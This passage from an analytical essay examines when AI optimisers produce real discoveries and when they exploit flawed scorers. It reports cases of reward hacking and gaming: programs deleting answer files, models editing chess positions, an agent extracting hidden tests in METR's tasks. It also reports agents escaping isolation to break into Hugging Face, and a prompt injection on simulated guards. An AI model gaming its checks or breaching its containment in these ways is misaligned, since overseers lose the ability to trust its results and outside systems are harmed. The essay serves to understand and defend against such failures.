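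Real searches differ from this model in ways that mostly make the problem worse. AlphaEvolve builds each new program on earlier ones that scored well, so its candidates are not independent, and a half-working exploit gets refined. It needs only thousands of programs, but each may try millions of constructions, any of which could hit a numerical flaw. However, a score of 10 in this example would look absurd next to legitimate scores of 4 or 5, and the researchers would investigate.

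The problem is harder when the scorer is a neural network. Developers often train language models with a "reward model", a network that has learned to predict which answers people will rate highly. Nobody can list its errors or remove them by rewriting a few lines of code. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make systematic mistakes, so a network that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the mistakes too. If training optimizes strongly enough for the predicted rating, that rating can keep rising while the answers get worse, as in the table.

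AlphaGo also had a learned scorer, its value network, but the true results of self-play games could correct the network's errors. A conversation with a chatbot has no final score that could correct a learned scorer in the same way.

Even with a perfect scorer, some gap would remain between the goal and the behavior. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticize the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that a model is guaranteed to deviate systematically from the intended objective, however well people specify it, because it can't represent the ideal behavior exactly, it learns from limited data, and its training stops short of the best solution.

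KataGo's weakness to rings is a good example of such a deviation, and a reminder that one need not amount to a rival goal.

### Five conditions and where they failed

The cases that went well had most or all of the following in common:

- **An exact scorer.** It measured what the designers wanted, such as a win or the size of a valid cap set.
- **A closed action space.** Nothing the system did could reach the scorer.
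- **A faithful simulator.** The setting in which the system learned or tested its ideas behaved like the real thing. In Go, the two are identical.
- **No lasting effects.** A lost practice game or a broken program changed nothing outside the computer.
- **Failures discarded in time.** The designers or the search threw out bad results before anyone relied on them.

Each of the troubled cases lacked at least one of these.

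| Case | Missing condition |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's crowded polygon points, irregular functions and 100 networks | An exact scorer |
| AlphaEvolve's puzzle with three guards | A faithful simulator, since the guards broke their own rules, and a closed action space |
| GenProg and the Darwin Gödel Machine | A closed action space, since programs could alter the evidence about themselves |
| Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer | An exact scorer, and failures discarded before the announcement |
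| Language models that edited the chess position | A closed action space |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's software tasks | A closed action space, since hidden tests and answers were within reach |
| Agents that broke into Hugging Face | A closed action space, no lasting effects, and failures discarded in time |
| AlphaGo in game 4 | Failures discarded in time, since every move counted |

The first two conditions depend on each other. An exact scorer protects the designers only if the system can't interfere with it. GenProg's scorer stopped being exact once a candidate program deleted the answer files.

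KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups of stones doesn't fit the table, because its training met the first three conditions. These conditions protect well against exploits and harm, but they don't prevent ordinary errors in unfamiliar situations.

Designers can sometimes create the conditions for a system that would otherwise have a lot of freedom. Epoch AI did this in its test on Erdős problems by allowing only a proof out of the container. This works for mathematics because a proof is worth having on its own. It would not work for an agent that manages a company, because nobody can score its goal exactly and people would use it for its lasting effects. Yudkowsky makes the same objection about very large real-world tasks, which nobody can safely fail a thousand times for practice.

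### Evidence that has been through a filter

The last condition, discarding failures in time, also distorts the published record. Suppose one laboratory's system cheats in 30 percent of its runs and another's never cheats. Both laboratories check every result carefully and publish their first 20 valid constructions. A reader who sees only the two lists can't tell which system cheats, because the likelihood ratio is 1, even though both systems could have cheated.

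Most of the discoveries, including FunSearch's programs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, have been through a filter like this. Reports of exploits go through a different filter, which favors funny or alarming cases. We therefore can't use the numbers of published discoveries and exploits to judge how often either occurs.

A usable rate of misbehavior would require tasks chosen in advance, real opportunities to misbehave, and a report on every run. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol offered real opportunities, and METR looked for cheating in every attempt. The amount it found is hard to reconcile with the optimistic estimates above.

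### Novelty and conduct side by side

Sorting the main cases by output and by behavior puts something in every cell:

| | Intended behavior | Unintended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **New output** | AlphaGo's move 37, FunSearch's cap set, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme, Astra's solutions to Erdős problems | The attack on Hugging Face through unknown security flaws; perhaps AlphaEvolve's spacing of its 100 networks |
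| **Familiar output** | The standard openings that AlphaZero rediscovered, the records that AlphaEvolve only matched | The crowded polygon points, the prompt injection on the guards, the edited chess positions, the hidden answers that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted |

The table leaves out plain errors such as KataGo's lost rings, and move 37 is in the top row only for its rarity.

These cases weren't systematically sampled, so the number in each cell means little. But the five conditions separate the two columns better than novelty does. The successes on the left had a scorer the system couldn't fool or reach, and every case on the right lacked at least one condition. This pattern deserves some caution because the conditions came from studying the same cases. A fair test would apply them to cases nobody has looked at yet.

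An optimist can point out that few of the cases involve behavior that was both new and unintended. Most of the documented exploits were already known, so engineers can prepare for them. Even in the Hugging Face case, the agents' inventiveness doesn't explain their misconduct. OpenAI's training had already rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and the setup left them a route to the internet. Better scorers in training and tighter isolation would have addressed both causes without making the agents less inventive.

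A pessimist can answer that the cell was almost empty because earlier systems weren't capable enough to fill it. Its one clear entry comes from some of the most capable agents in the record, which also had the most freedom. Examiners are also least likely to recognize new exploits, so the table may be missing some. And engineers who tighten isolation can close only the gaps they know about, while these agents got through by finding new ones.

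These replies are compatible, and both seem largely right. In the cases so far, flawed scorers and impossible tasks, not novelty, pushed agents toward misbehavior. But once an agent is pushed that way, its ability to invent determines how many barriers will stop it. We can't estimate the size of this effect from AlphaGo's games, because no discovery in Go could have let it act outside the game.
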